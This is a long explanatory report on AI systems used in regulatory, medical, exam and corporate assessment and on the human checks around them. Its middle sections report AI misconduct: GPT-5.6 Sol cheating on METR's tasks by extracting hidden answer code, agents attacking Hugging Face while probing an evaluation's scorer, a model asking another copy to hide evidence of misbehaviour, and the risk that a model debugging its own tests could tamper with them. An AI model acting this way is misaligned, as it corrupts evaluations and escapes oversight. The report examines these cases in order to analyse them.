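Some authorities already use AI for assessment, with very different amounts of human checking. Their practice shows which arrangements they will accept, but it is weaker evidence of accuracy because unnoticed errors don't appear in their records. The table groups the main examples under the four arrangements described at the start.

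| Assessment | What the AI does | What people do | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drug and device reviews | Searches and summarises data, drafts documents | Check the output and decide | Mostly single steps, moving towards primary assessor |
| UK supervision of about 9,000 small financial firms (planned) | Monitors the firms | Concentrate on more complex supervision | Primary assessor, perhaps sole assessor for firms that raise no alarm |
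| Written answers in Texas school tests | Scores the answers | Rescore about a quarter | Primary assessor for that quarter, sole assessor for the rest |
| Diabetic eye screening | Issues the screening result | Take the photographs, treat patients | Sole assessor |
| Chest X-rays | Reports those it classifies as normal | Report all the others | Sole assessor for the X-rays it reports |
| Breast screening in a Swedish trial | Scores each mammogram for risk | Read every mammogram at least once | One step, alongside human assessors |

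### The US Food and Drug Administration

The FDA gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa in June 2025. *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026) lists intended uses that include summarising reports of side effects, comparing product labels and identifying sites to inspect. Staff had to gather the documents and put them into Elsa themselves. A reviewer who asked for a summary usually had the original at hand, and she still carried out the evaluation herself, using Elsa for one step.

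Early accounts of Elsa's accuracy conflicted. One reviewer told RAPS (2025), a professional society for people who work in regulation, that they had used Elsa to query test reports and compare them with international standards. They checked its answers and found only two minor mistakes. But in July 2025, six current and former officials told CNN that Elsa cited studies that did not exist, according to PharmExec's *Can AI Accelerate Clinical Review at FDA?* (2025). One of them said that anything they did not have time to double-check was unreliable. Another, whom Futurism quotes, complained of losing a lot of time because they had to be extra vigilant.

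Both accounts may be right. The satisfied reviewer had uploaded the documents Elsa needed, and thought this explained why it made few errors. Jeremy Walsh, then the FDA's chief AI officer, similarly claimed in RAPS's *FDA* (2025) that Elsa could not invent things when it worked from a document library and had to cite its sources, but conceded that otherwise it could, like any large language model. Requiring citations makes an invented study easier to catch, but it doesn't stop a model from misreporting a real one, which staff also complained about, according to The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system*.

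These accounts don't give an error rate, because the reviewer did not say how many answers contained the two mistakes, and the six people who talked to a journalist may have been unusually dissatisfied. Athni reports that the FDA has since replaced Elsa's underlying model, Anthropic's Claude, with Google's Gemini, so experience with the first version may not apply to the present one.

The FDA added AI agents in December 2025, made their use voluntary and held a two-month contest for staff to build their own. In May 2026 it launched Elsa 4.0, which can run custom agents, analyse data and generate documents. The agency also merged more than 40 sources of application and submission data into one platform, HALO, and began connecting Elsa to it. A reviewer can now ask Elsa to find the evidence as well as summarise it. If the reviewer has an agent find the relevant studies, analyse them and draft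 the evaluation, the agent is close to being the primary assessor.

The FDA states in its May announcement that "human subject matter experts verify all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation". The announcement doesn't give Elsa's error rate, how many errors the experts catch, or how long the checking takes. The checking time matters because the agency promotes Elsa as a way to save time. In the video that introduced Elsa, Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, cited a reviewer who now needed six minutes for a task that used to take a couple of days. If the task used to take 16 hours, the reviewer could spend four hours verifying the result and still save about three quarters of her time. With only ten minutes of checking she would save nearly all of it, but she could hardly have verified all the inputs and analysis.

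Even a careful check of everything Elsa produced would not reveal evidence it had missed. Athni describes a reviewer of a new implantable device who needs earlier submissions, trial results and malfunction reports from several databases. Elsa could miss any of these.

Experts may be unable to verify some AI conclusions by rereading the evidence. *FDA officials discuss new AI tool HALO, other applications of AI* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Steven Musser, an FDA associate commissioner, praised AI tools at a conference in May 2026 for "drawing conclusions that we as humans cannot see". He had just given the example of unusual patterns in imports. The FDA could test such a conclusion by opening the suspect shipments and some that the AI had passed, but an expert who only reread the same records might have no basis for agreeing or disagreeing.

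The agency has published more about how many people use AI and how fast it is. In December 2025, the FDA said more than 70% of staff used Elsa voluntarily. The Decoder's *FDA bets on AI and cloud monitoring for clinical trials* later reported that over 80% used generative AI, up from about 1% in early 2025. In April 2026, the US health secretary told Congress that more than 90% of the agency's reviewers were using AI tools, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled* (2026). These figures show that staff find the tools useful for something, but a reviewer who uses Elsa only to edit emails may be counted the same as one who relies on it to analyse a trial.

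Makary said that the FDA was using AI to help identify low-risk facilities for a pilot programme of one-day inspections. If the AI classifies a dangerous factory as low-risk, inspectors will have less time to discover the mistake, and a clean report might then seem to confirm the classification. The FDA could measure the problem by giving a random sample of these facilities a full inspection.

FDA officials describe their approach as "human in the lead". Hogan Lovells, a law firm that advises companies on FDA matters, reports that the officials said AI was not currently making regulatory decisions, but that they would not rule out its doing so in the future. Most of the people who introduced Elsa have since left. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that Makary, Walsh and the acting chief information officer have departed, and quotes a former FDA official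 who found it unclear who now governed AI across the agency. In September the FDA created the post of deputy commissioner for technology and AI, which BioSpace's *Mikhail, Davis embody the FDA’s stabilization, Seehafer signals AI revolution is coming* describes as the first of its kind.

Checking an AI system's work also takes staff. The US health department dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 and later rehired some of them. Athni warns that sudden cuts could leave the agency unable to rigorously check the work of Elsa, its AI assistant. The FDA still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026 (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). A shortage of reviewers makes an AI assistant more attractive but leaves fewer people to catch its mistakes.

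### Financial supervision in Britain and Germany

The UK Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms and markets, wants to become an "agentic regulator". The National Law Review (2026) describes its plan for a "market first responder agent" to supervise around 9,000 small firms that report transactions in wholesale markets, so that FCA supervisors are free for more complex work. The FCA also plans to use AI tools to oversee the 60,000 legal and accounting firms that will come under its money-laundering supervision in 2028, and generative AI to review documents that firms submit.

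The FCA receives a billion rows of market data a day. A person reading one row a second would need almost 32 years to read one day's data, so the realistic alternatives to the agent are using other software or having people check a small sample. Even an imperfect agent could well be an improvement on those.

The agent's role depends on what happens to the firms it does not flag. When it flags a firm and a supervisor investigates, the agent is at most a primary assessor, and she can dismiss a false alarm. If nobody looks at the other firms, the agent is their sole assessor, and its decision not to flag them amounts to a finding that they are in order. Suppose it flags 450 of the 9,000 firms and 1% of the rest have a serious problem. About 86 firms with serious problems would then go unnoticed, and the FCA's files would record only the flagged firms. Supervisors would have to examine some unflagged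 firms at random to find out whether the agent was missing problems.

The Mills Review recommended the agentic model to the FCA and advised it to set its tolerances and thresholds so that closer monitoring would not discourage innovation or reasonable risk-taking. A lower threshold for raising an alarm catches more misconduct but subjects more honest firms to questions. Somebody at the FCA has to choose the threshold, and that choice is a value judgement even if the agent applies it thousands of times without further instruction.

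Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, already uses software to scan public tenders for signs that companies are rigging their bids. It says its advanced technologies complement legal and economic analysis. If the software flags an innocent pattern, investigators will probably find that out when they look for evidence of a cartel, but they have no similar chance to discover a cartel that the software missed.

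A proposal from Germany has the same gap. Björn Fastabend, who heads a data unit at the financial regulator BaFin, wants AI to analyse every new filing before a supervisor opens it. XBRL's *AI on autopilot?* summarises his plan, in which a second AI would catch invented problems, supervisors would verify findings with conventional data tools, and any finding that led to regulatory action would have a traceable record. These are sensible protections against false findings, but they would not help when the first AI overlooks a bank's troubles, because there would be no finding to check. Supervisors might also read a filing less closely if the AI's analysis is reassuring.

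### Texas's school tests

In Texas, software sets the final score for most written answers in a large public exam, the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR). Pupils take STAAR from third grade, at about eight years old, to high school. The state added many more written questions in 2023 and began scoring the answers by computer that December.

*Texas will use computers to grade written answers on this year's STAAR tests* (Texas Tribune, 2024) reports that the state's scoring program learned from 3,000 answers that had each been through two rounds of human scoring. The state expected to save $15 million to $20 million a year and to hire fewer than 2,000 human scorers, down from about 6,000 the year before. Officials said the program differs from chatbots such as ChatGPT because it only assigns scores and does not keep learning as it works.

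People rescore about a quarter of the answers. These include answers the program scored with low confidence and answers of a kind it can't handle, such as those with a lot of slang or another language. The state also sends people a random sample. The computer's score stands for the rest unless somebody asks for a review. England's exam boards could not do this under Ofqual's present rules.

Human scoring provides different evidence depending on which of the three reasons prompted it, and a single agreement figure for the whole quarter would mix these together. If people often disagree with the program on answers it scored with low confidence, this may show only that the low confidence was justified. The random sample can reveal mistakes the program made with high confidence, and it is the only one of the three that gives a fair estimate of the overall error rate.

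Some district leaders noticed a sharp increase in zeros when computer scoring began. The increase was a reason to investigate, but it was weak evidence against the program, because many students who take the high-school tests in December are retaking them after failing.

Parents and schools can request a human rescore for a $50 fee, which the state waives if the score rises. Dallas's school district requested rescores of thousands of tests from spring 2024, and local news outlets reported that roughly four in ten received a higher score. That share is not an estimate of how often the computer was wrong, because the district had an incentive to choose tests whose scores looked too low, and a second human scorer would have raised some of them even if a person had scored them first.

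Suppose the program scores 100,000 tests, 2,000 of them too low and 2,000 too high. A district appeals 3,000 scores that look suspicious, of which 1,200 are too low. If a rescore raises exactly those 1,200, 40% of the appeals succeed, although only 4% of all the scores were wrong. The appeals also leave 2,800 of the 4,000 errors in place, including every score that was too high. A much worse program or a somewhat better one could produce the same success rate, depending on how well the district chose which scores to appeal.

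Unlike statistics, appeals correct the scores of particular children, but they do so unevenly. A district with staff to review its results can find promising cases and risk the fees, while a parent may not know that a computer scored the test.

### Diagnoses without a clinician

Medicine has the clearest cases of AI acting as the sole assessor, and some of the best evidence. Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, long before the patient notices. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to screen for this damage without a clinician interpreting the images or the result. It was the first device authorised to do this.

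A member of staff at an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's eyes. The software either reports more than mild disease and refers the patient to an eye specialist, or reports a negative result and recommends another test in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor, it gives no result.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested the system in primary care clinics. The trial compared the AI's results with the reference standard from a specialist centre, which used wider photographs and cross-sectional scans of the retina that the AI did not have. This was a harder and more informative test than comparing the AI with a local doctor who had looked at the same pictures.

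| | More than mild disease | Mild or no disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI refers the patient | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| AI gives a negative result | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Total | 198 | 621 | 819 |

The sensitivity was 87.4% and the specificity 89.5%. About 4% of the patients with a negative result had the disease. In a clinic where only one patient in ten has it, with the same sensitivity and specificity, about 1.5% of the negative results would be wrong and about half of the referrals would be false alarms.

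Strict limits on its use make these errors easier to accept. The FDA authorised the system for adults with diabetes who had not been diagnosed with diabetic retinopathy. It is unsuitable for pregnant patients, in whom the disease can advance quickly, and for people with symptoms such as persistent loss of vision. A specialist examines everyone who tests positive, and most patients whose disease is missed have another chance of detection if they return a year later. The software looks for only one disease, so a patient with a negative result could still have another eye disease such as glaucoma.

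In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which reports a chest X-ray by itself only if it is highly confident that nothing is abnormal. Radiologists report the rest. In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), Plesner and colleagues tested a commercial system of this type on X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals and compared its results with a reference standard set by experienced chest radiologists.

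The system recognised 1,090 of 1,100 abnormal X-rays, a sensitivity of 99.1%, but would have cleared only 120 of the 429 normal ones. It would therefore have issued 130 reports without a radiologist, and 10 of them, almost 8%, would have been wrong. A hospital can use the sensitivity to estimate how many abnormal X-rays the system will miss, but a patient who receives an automatic all-clear needs to know the 8% error rate.

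The AI identified more of the abnormal X-rays than the radiologists' original reports, which identified only 72%. For critical X-rays, the AI identified 99.8% and the reports 93.5%. Some of the difference may arise because radiologists can deliberately leave out harmless or already known abnormalities. The saving in work was modest, because the 130 automatic reports were less than 9% of the total. In a hospital with fewer sick patients, the AI might clear a larger share.

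Large trials of AI in breast screening have mostly kept a person involved. European programmes commonly have two radiologists read each mammogram. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial in which an AI and two radiologists read the mammograms of 55,581 women in Stockholm. Relying on the AI's flags alone would have found 246 cancers, compared with 250 for the two radiologists and 261 for one radiologist with the AI. Even with the AI as the only reader, radiologists would still have discussed the flagged mammograms and decided which women to call back, so the AI would have been the sole assessor only of the mammograms it did not flag.

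The Swedish MASAI trial, by Lång and colleagues, went further by changing the care women received. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, the software sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas. Radiologists in that group did 44% fewer readings and found 338 cancers, compared with 262 in the double-reading group.

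Some tumours would never have caused harm, so finding more cancers does not prove that screening misses fewer dangerous ones. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next appointment. There were about 1.6 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.8 without it, so there was no sign that the reduced workload had led to more missed cancers. Exam boards and financial regulators have no equivalent of interval cancers, which reveal many screening mistakes without anyone having to look for them. The result supports using AI with at least one radiologist, and using it with none would require a separate trial.

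### How companies check their agents

Private companies run most AI agents and seldom publish how they check them. Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026). They concentrated on 86 systems in regular or pilot use, in fields from banking to health care.

People verified the output in 74% of these systems (about 23), AI judges did in 52% (about 16), and both did in 39% (about 12). Only 31 respondents answered this question, so even if they were a random sample, the 95% interval for the first figure would run from 57% to 86%. The sample probably wasn't random, because Pan and colleagues recruited partly through their own professional networks, and they expect some bias from this. About four teams used an AI judge without human verification, which shows that the practice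 exists but not how common it is.

The agents also had few chances to make mistakes unobserved. In 68% of the systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Several of the interviewed teams let their agents only read data or make suggestions. For example, one agent recommends fixes for faults in a computer system, and engineers carry them out. An auditing agent that conducts an investigation and writes the report has much more independence. The survey predates the most capable current models, and companies may have loosened these limits since.

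All the interviewed teams that used AI judges combined them with human review. Some had the judge score its confidence in each answer, then sent the low-confidence answers to experts and a random sample of the high-confidence ones to human reviewers. Texas has adopted much the same procedure. Pan and colleagues do not report how many errors the random checks found.

Fifteen of the 20 teams had no formal set of test cases with known answers. They relied on users' comments, monitoring and comparing two versions. Users are likely to complain about answers that are obviously wrong or leave them worse off, so a team that depends on complaints will learn about those errors first.

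One of the interviewed teams runs an agent that helps clinicians obtain insurers' approval for treatment. It looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary and identifies risks, always in that order. Checking this work is slow, because the team may learn of a mistake only when an approval is late or somebody loses money. If the agent wrongly concludes that a treatment is unnecessary and the clinician accepts this, the clinician may not apply for approval, and the team might never learn of the mistake.

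## Reported cases of AI evaluations that misled or could not be relied on

The public knows about failed AI evaluations mostly because outsiders noticed something wrong or evaluators disclosed a doubt. Harm occurred in two of the cases below. Deloitte gave a government a report with invented sources, and OpenAI's agents attacked a real company during a test. Anthropic and METR disclosed weaknesses in their own evaluations but reported no resulting harm. Critics also object to AI judges from the same family as the model being assessed. They infer this problem from Anthropic's published methods, and nobody has shown that it made a particular score wrong.

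### Invented sources in a report to the Australian government

Australia's welfare system automates some of its penalties. In December 2024 the country's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to check whether the computer system behind them was working as intended. Deloitte had to compare the system's code with legislation and policy and then issue a statement of assurance. The department would be accountable for relying on this evaluation.

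Deloitte described two uses of AI in a letter that the Department of Finance later released. With the employment department's consent, it analysed the code with a tool based on ChatGPT. At the end of the project, staff also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's in-house assistant, to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the report's citations. A language model can fill gaps in a reference with plausible but false details, although completing the citations probably looked like clerical work.

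Deloitte's staff had been trained to check AI output against the source material. They corrected some errors in their review but missed others. The client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, had little time for a final check. In an email on Tuesday 1 July 2025, it proposed to send Deloitte any remaining edits by the end of Wednesday, and the final report is dated that Friday.

Chris Rudge, an outside reader who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford with a book that seemed outside her field. According to Castanet's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*, he knew at once that the book was either an AI's invention or "the world's best kept secret". He found up to 20 errors in the report and alerted the media.

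On 22 August a journalist sent the department a list of problems with the report. The report cited two books attributed to Crawford that did not exist, one of them on five pages. It also cited an article attributed to Carolyn Adams that did not seem to exist. An article by Terry Carney was real, but the report gave it the wrong title and used it to support a point about software design, when Carney was arguing against excessive conditions on welfare. Rudge considered the treatment of the court case more serious. The report, which was effectively an audit of whether the department was obeying the law, misdescribed the case and included an invented quotation from the judge.

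Deloitte wrote on 2 September that it had told the department the nature and cause of the errors. The department disputed this on 8 September, saying that Deloitte had apologised for poorly transcribed references but had never mentioned AI as the cause. The department also said that Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI.

The department demanded that Deloitte repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11. A spokesperson later told CFO Dive that Deloitte had refunded more than A$97,000, roughly 22% of a contract originally worth about A$440,000.

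Jacobs reports in *Deloitte admits AI hallucinated quotes in government report, offers partial refund* that the corrected report lists 127 works instead of 141. Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings, and the department agreed that the report's substance still stood. Rudge replied that nobody could trust recommendations based on a flawed and originally undisclosed method.

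A false footnote doesn't show that Deloitte misread the code, which it had analysed with a different tool. But the findings were cleared by Deloitte's own review, directed by its chief risk officer. That review also seems to have missed something, because the page for the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records that a further corrected version replaced the first corrected version in February 2026.

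Deloitte's human review missed errors that are unusually easy to check. The list of 141 references shrank by 14. If 14 of them were false, a reviewer who looked up 20 references at random would have had a 90% chance of finding at least one false one. Looking up all 141, at five minutes each, would have taken about 12 hours. The misuse of Carney's article is harder to catch, because a reviewer would have to read the article as well as find it.

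A similar case followed a year later in Western Australia, where the state government had paid Deloitte A$166,000 for a report on merging three universities. *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes fake references and wrong sums in the report. Outsiders again found the errors, this time "internet sleuths" (Times Higher Education, *Revise and resubmit*, 2026). The state demanded its money back and suspended Deloitte from most government work for three months (Head Topics, *Deloitte Banned from WA Government Work After AI Report Errors*).

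Officials there also said that the errors had not changed the core modelling or the findings. The claim needs more proof here than in the first case because a wrong sum, unlike most wrong footnotes, can directly change a cost-benefit analysis. Confirming it would require redoing the calculations.

### A score that depended on how the testers counted cheating

In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR is a human organisation, but an auditing agent would have faced the same difficulty. The test consists of over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR uses the results to estimate a time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time.

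Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard software. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated those attempts.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
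|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

An invented example shows how the rule for scoring cheating can matter so much. A model attempts ten long tasks. It solves two honestly, cheats on five and fails three. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if cheating counts as success. If the testers discard the cheating attempts, it has solved two of the remaining five, or 40%. The model passes the 50% line that defines the time horizon only if cheating counts as success.

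None of the rules is clearly right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model for something other than the skill the task was meant to measure. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Counting cheating as failure and discarding it also work only if METR detects the cheating. METR thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

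METR therefore regards none of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models, and that Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based these conclusions on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores. The conclusions may well be right, but the scores came from OpenAI, whose model METR was assessing.

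OpenAI also had to review and approve METR's post before publication. The two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. An authority that relies on an outside evaluator should find out what the evaluator was free to publish.

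METR is somewhat reassured that Sol cheated openly and that OpenAI detected incidents of misbehaviour in its own use of the model and shared them with METR. This suggests that worse tendencies would also have come to light. But METR could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. The incidents OpenAI reported already included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

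This makes the behaviour hard to use as evidence either way, because frequent misbehaviour is partly reassuring and a sharp fall in it could be worrying. Tests with planted faults, like those of AI auditors, would help. METR considers it impossible to validate a company's monitoring in an ordinary test before release, and thinks validation would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

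AI systems that cheat on an evaluation can also affect systems outside it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR reported in August that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. An authority therefore has to protect the scorer from the system it is scoring, whether the scorer is a program, an AI judge or a person.

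### A model that helped to debug its own tests

In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report released with the model in February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had used Opus 4.6 extensively in the model's own evaluation. Staff had it debug the testing software, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic warned that a misaligned model, one with goals its developers did not intend, could influence the tools meant to measure it, and that busy teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

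Anthropic thought the risk was not significant in this case because it believes models trained by its current methods are unlikely to have dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, and because it found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.

The second reason is partly circular, because if Opus 4.6 had tampered with the tests, the tampering might be why they found nothing. The first reason does not have this problem, because it concerns how Anthropic trains its models in general. Evidence from outside testers who used their own software would also avoid it.

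A made-up example shows how much weaker the second reason can become. Suppose there is a 2% chance before testing that the model has dangerous goals, and that sound tests would reveal such goals 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm. A clean result then lowers the chance to about 0.2%. Now suppose that a model with such goals would have had a 50% chance of disabling the tests. The tests would then reveal the goals only 45% of the time, and a clean result would lower the chance only to about 1.1%. Most of the remaining confidence would come from the low initial estimate of 2%, which is Anthropic's first reason.

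An assessment that finds no problems is stronger evidence if the model could not have hidden its goals. According to METR's March review (METR, 2026), Anthropic's separate sabotage risk report claims that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from such an assessment. This claim is about what the model can do, so the evidence for it must also come from tests or from people's experience with the model, and it matters whether the model worked on those tests.

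Anthropic also had evidence that did not come from the test software. The company had to decide whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. The model's benchmark scores had roughly reached the levels at which they could no longer rule this out on their own. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on impressions of how the model handled long, complex work and on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed it could do the whole job with current or near-future setups. A bug in the tests could not have changed the employees' experience of working with the model, but they were judging their own employer's product.

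Anthropic also had people review the findings. One team criticised the report that other teams had written about the model's capabilities, and the chief executive and another senior official made the decision. These reviewers could question the interpretation of a score in the report, but the score might still have come from code that Opus 4.6 had repaired. To judge the score, they would have needed to know which repairs it had made.

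Such repairs could also go wrong without sabotage. Suppose a test crashes whenever a model takes more than an hour, and Opus 4.6 fixes it by ending every run after 50 minutes. The test now works, but a model that needs 55 minutes fails it and seems less capable than it is. A tired engineer might approve the fix because the crashes stopped. Anthropic could guard against both sabotage and mistakes by having people rerun a sample of the tests with software that the model had never touched.

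Anthropic reported no distorted result, so this is a disclosed risk rather than a known failure. The disclosure covers one model and doesn't show how the company prepared its tests for later ones. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the commentator Peter Wildeford, who credited Anthropic with publishing more than most companies would. He argued that openness cannot replace oversight, and called for independent evaluators with real authority.

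### Judges from the same family

Opus 4.6 worked on the tests themselves. Anthropic later had Claude Opus 4.7 help judge its successor, Opus 4.8. Opus 4.7 summarised Opus 4.8's training records so that Anthropic could look for worrying behaviour, and scored how well Opus 4.8 followed the company's written principles for Claude. Anthropic acknowledges in the system card that these scores may inherit Opus 4.7's biases.

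Anthropic tested whether the judge, a Claude model, favoured its own model family by checking whether it gave higher scores to work attributed to Claude. Critics object that this test detects bias towards a name but misses errors the judge shares with the model it is grading, because the judge would approve those errors whatever name was on the work.

The objection is plausible, since Goel and colleagues found that AI judges overrate models similar to themselves. But it is still an inference, because the critics have not identified a transcript that Opus 4.7 scored wrongly for this reason. The UK's AI Security Institute and the company Andon Labs also tested Opus 4.8, though on a smaller range of behaviour.

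A judge from the same model family can also be useful. Anthropic let another of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, read internal discussions of the assessment and a nearly final draft of the system card. Mythos Preview considered the assessment mostly accurate but noted several gaps, including the lack of a test for models that behave well in training only to avoid being changed. People can check an omission like this themselves, so it is worth knowing about even when a related model finds it. Mythos Preview's overall verdict is much harder to check, and would be weak evidence if the two models had the same blind spots.

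The same doubt applies to a figure Anthropic published in September 2026. The company estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, and noted that its own models had made the ratings. Deciding whether Claude leads a project takes judgement, and a Claude model might give Claude too much or too little credit. A large rise can be real even if both percentages are wrong, as long as the rater applied the same standard in both months. Anthropic could test whether the standard stayed the same by having people rate a random sample of projects from each month without seeing the model's ratings.

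### What a case can prove

Deloitte trained its staff to check AI output against the sources, but the invented books are enough to show that such training does not guarantee they will do so. Rudge recognised a false title because he knew the field and the supposed author. A government department could therefore ask one specialist to read the references before it accepts a report.

The number of known cases is very weak evidence of how common such failures are. Suppose consultants deliver 1,000 AI-assisted reports in a year. If 50 of them (5%) contain invented sources and outsiders discover one in ten of those, five cases will become known. Five cases will also become known if only five reports (0.5%) contain invented sources and outsiders discover them all.

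Some failures are also much easier to discover than others. Deloitte's report was public, and it attributed invented books to living scholars, who could spot the error. A confidential safety assessment that gives too much weight to a poor experiment has few outside readers, and nothing in it would look absurd to them. The number of known cases depends partly on how openly evaluators report their own problems. Anthropic's use of Opus 4.6 on its own tests is known because the company published it, but a rival that did the same without disclosing it would appear to have a cleaner record.

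To estimate how often these failures happen, a government could take a random sample of the reports it bought in a year, including those nobody has complained about, look up every reference and redo the main calculations.

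## What laws and professional rules let an authority hand over

Laws and professional rules limit what an authority may leave to an AI, however accurate the AI is. They show what legislators, regulators and professional bodies have judged acceptable, and usually why. They are weaker evidence of what works, because many of them rest on judgments about risks and principles made before AI agents could carry out a whole evaluation.

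| Rule | What it covers | Can an AI's output stand without a person making the same judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| Ofqual's conditions | Regulated qualifications in England | No |
| Joint statement by four research organisations (2025) | Systematic reviews and similar work | The authors must justify the use and answer for it |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Important decisions about people in the EU | Only under three exceptions |
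| UK data protection law, as amended in 2025 | Important decisions about people in the UK | Usually, with safeguards |
| EU AI Act | Listed "high-risk" uses | Yes, if people can oversee and override the AI |
| FDA credibility framework | AI results that companies submit about drugs | Yes, if the company shows that the AI is credible for that use |

### Why Ofqual requires a human marker

In September 2023 Ofqual wrote to all awarding organisations, the bodies that issue qualifications, to confirm that using an AI as the only marker breaks its rules. *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* (2023), from the awarding organisation Gateway Qualifications, explains the reasoning. Ofqual defines an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking", using criteria to judge what a learner has achieved. An AI is not a person, so work marked only by an AI has not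 been marked by an assessor. Gateway applies the rule to work that schools and colleges mark themselves as well as to external exams.

Ofqual could change a definition, so its reasons for keeping it matter more than the definition itself. In its AI policy, Ofqual (2024) argues that bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency could make marking unfair. It calls its approach precautionary, which means that those who want AI marking have to show that it is good enough for a system that issues about 11 million certificates a year. Ofqual can keep the definition without proof that AI marks are worse than human ones.

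The rule still allows some computer marking, because Ofqual does not count a program as AI if human experts set its marking rules and it cannot adapt beyond them. Such a program can mark one-word answers like "oxygen". A language model might give the same marks, but nobody has decided in advance how it will treat each answer.

Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026) adds an objection to AI marking based on what students have a right to expect. Students work for years on the understanding that trained examiners will mark their exams, which Ofqual describes as part of a social contract. Better accuracy would not answer this objection by itself, though it might if it led the public to accept AI marking.

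Students can also challenge a mark and have a second person review it. In January 2026, Ofqual's chief regulator, Sir Ian Bauckham, told MPs that AI still makes mistakes and is hard to challenge, according to Schools Week's *Ofqual boss ‘signals anxiety’ to DfE about AI in A-level coursework*. Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026) reports his warning that appeals would be "complex and difficult" if an AI had been the primary marker.

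Ofqual sees promise in using AI for quality assurance and for training markers. In quality assurance, an AI might flag an examiner whose marking has become harsher since lunch. If the flag is wrong, a senior examiner loses some time checking it, but students keep the marks that human examiners gave them. Training carries a less obvious risk, because an AI that gives feedback to new examiners could teach them its biases, which they would then carry into marking done without AI.

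### How much human involvement is enough

Ofqual's policy rules out AI as the "sole" marker, while Williamson writes that using it as the "sole or primary" marker would not comply. If an AI marks every script and examiners re-mark a fifth of them, four fifths of the students have had only an AI marker, which the policy forbids. If examiners instead glance at every AI mark and approve it, the AI is arguably no longer the sole marker but is certainly the primary one, so only Williamson's wording clearly rules this out.

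Williamson leaves open how much human involvement is enough for accountability, which she considers a key regulatory question. Her research survey also includes a proposal to accept AI scores that nobody can fully explain, as long as they are at least as accurate as human scores and a significant part of the scoring rests on explainable, relevant features. The proposal's supporters have not yet settled what "significant" and "explainable" mean.

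For coursework that teachers mark, *AI Use in Assessments* (2025), from the exam boards' joint body, JCQ, lets schools decide whether teachers may use AI to help with marking. Whatever the AI's result, a person must read all of the work and decide what mark it deserves, and the teacher remains responsible for that mark.

A teacher who follows this rule exactly still has to do all the reading and judging, so the AI saves little time. The rule would be hard to enforce because a teacher who skims an essay and enters the AI's mark can leave the same record as one who marked it properly. It also doesn't require teachers to decide on a mark before they see the AI's, which would at least stop them anchoring on it.

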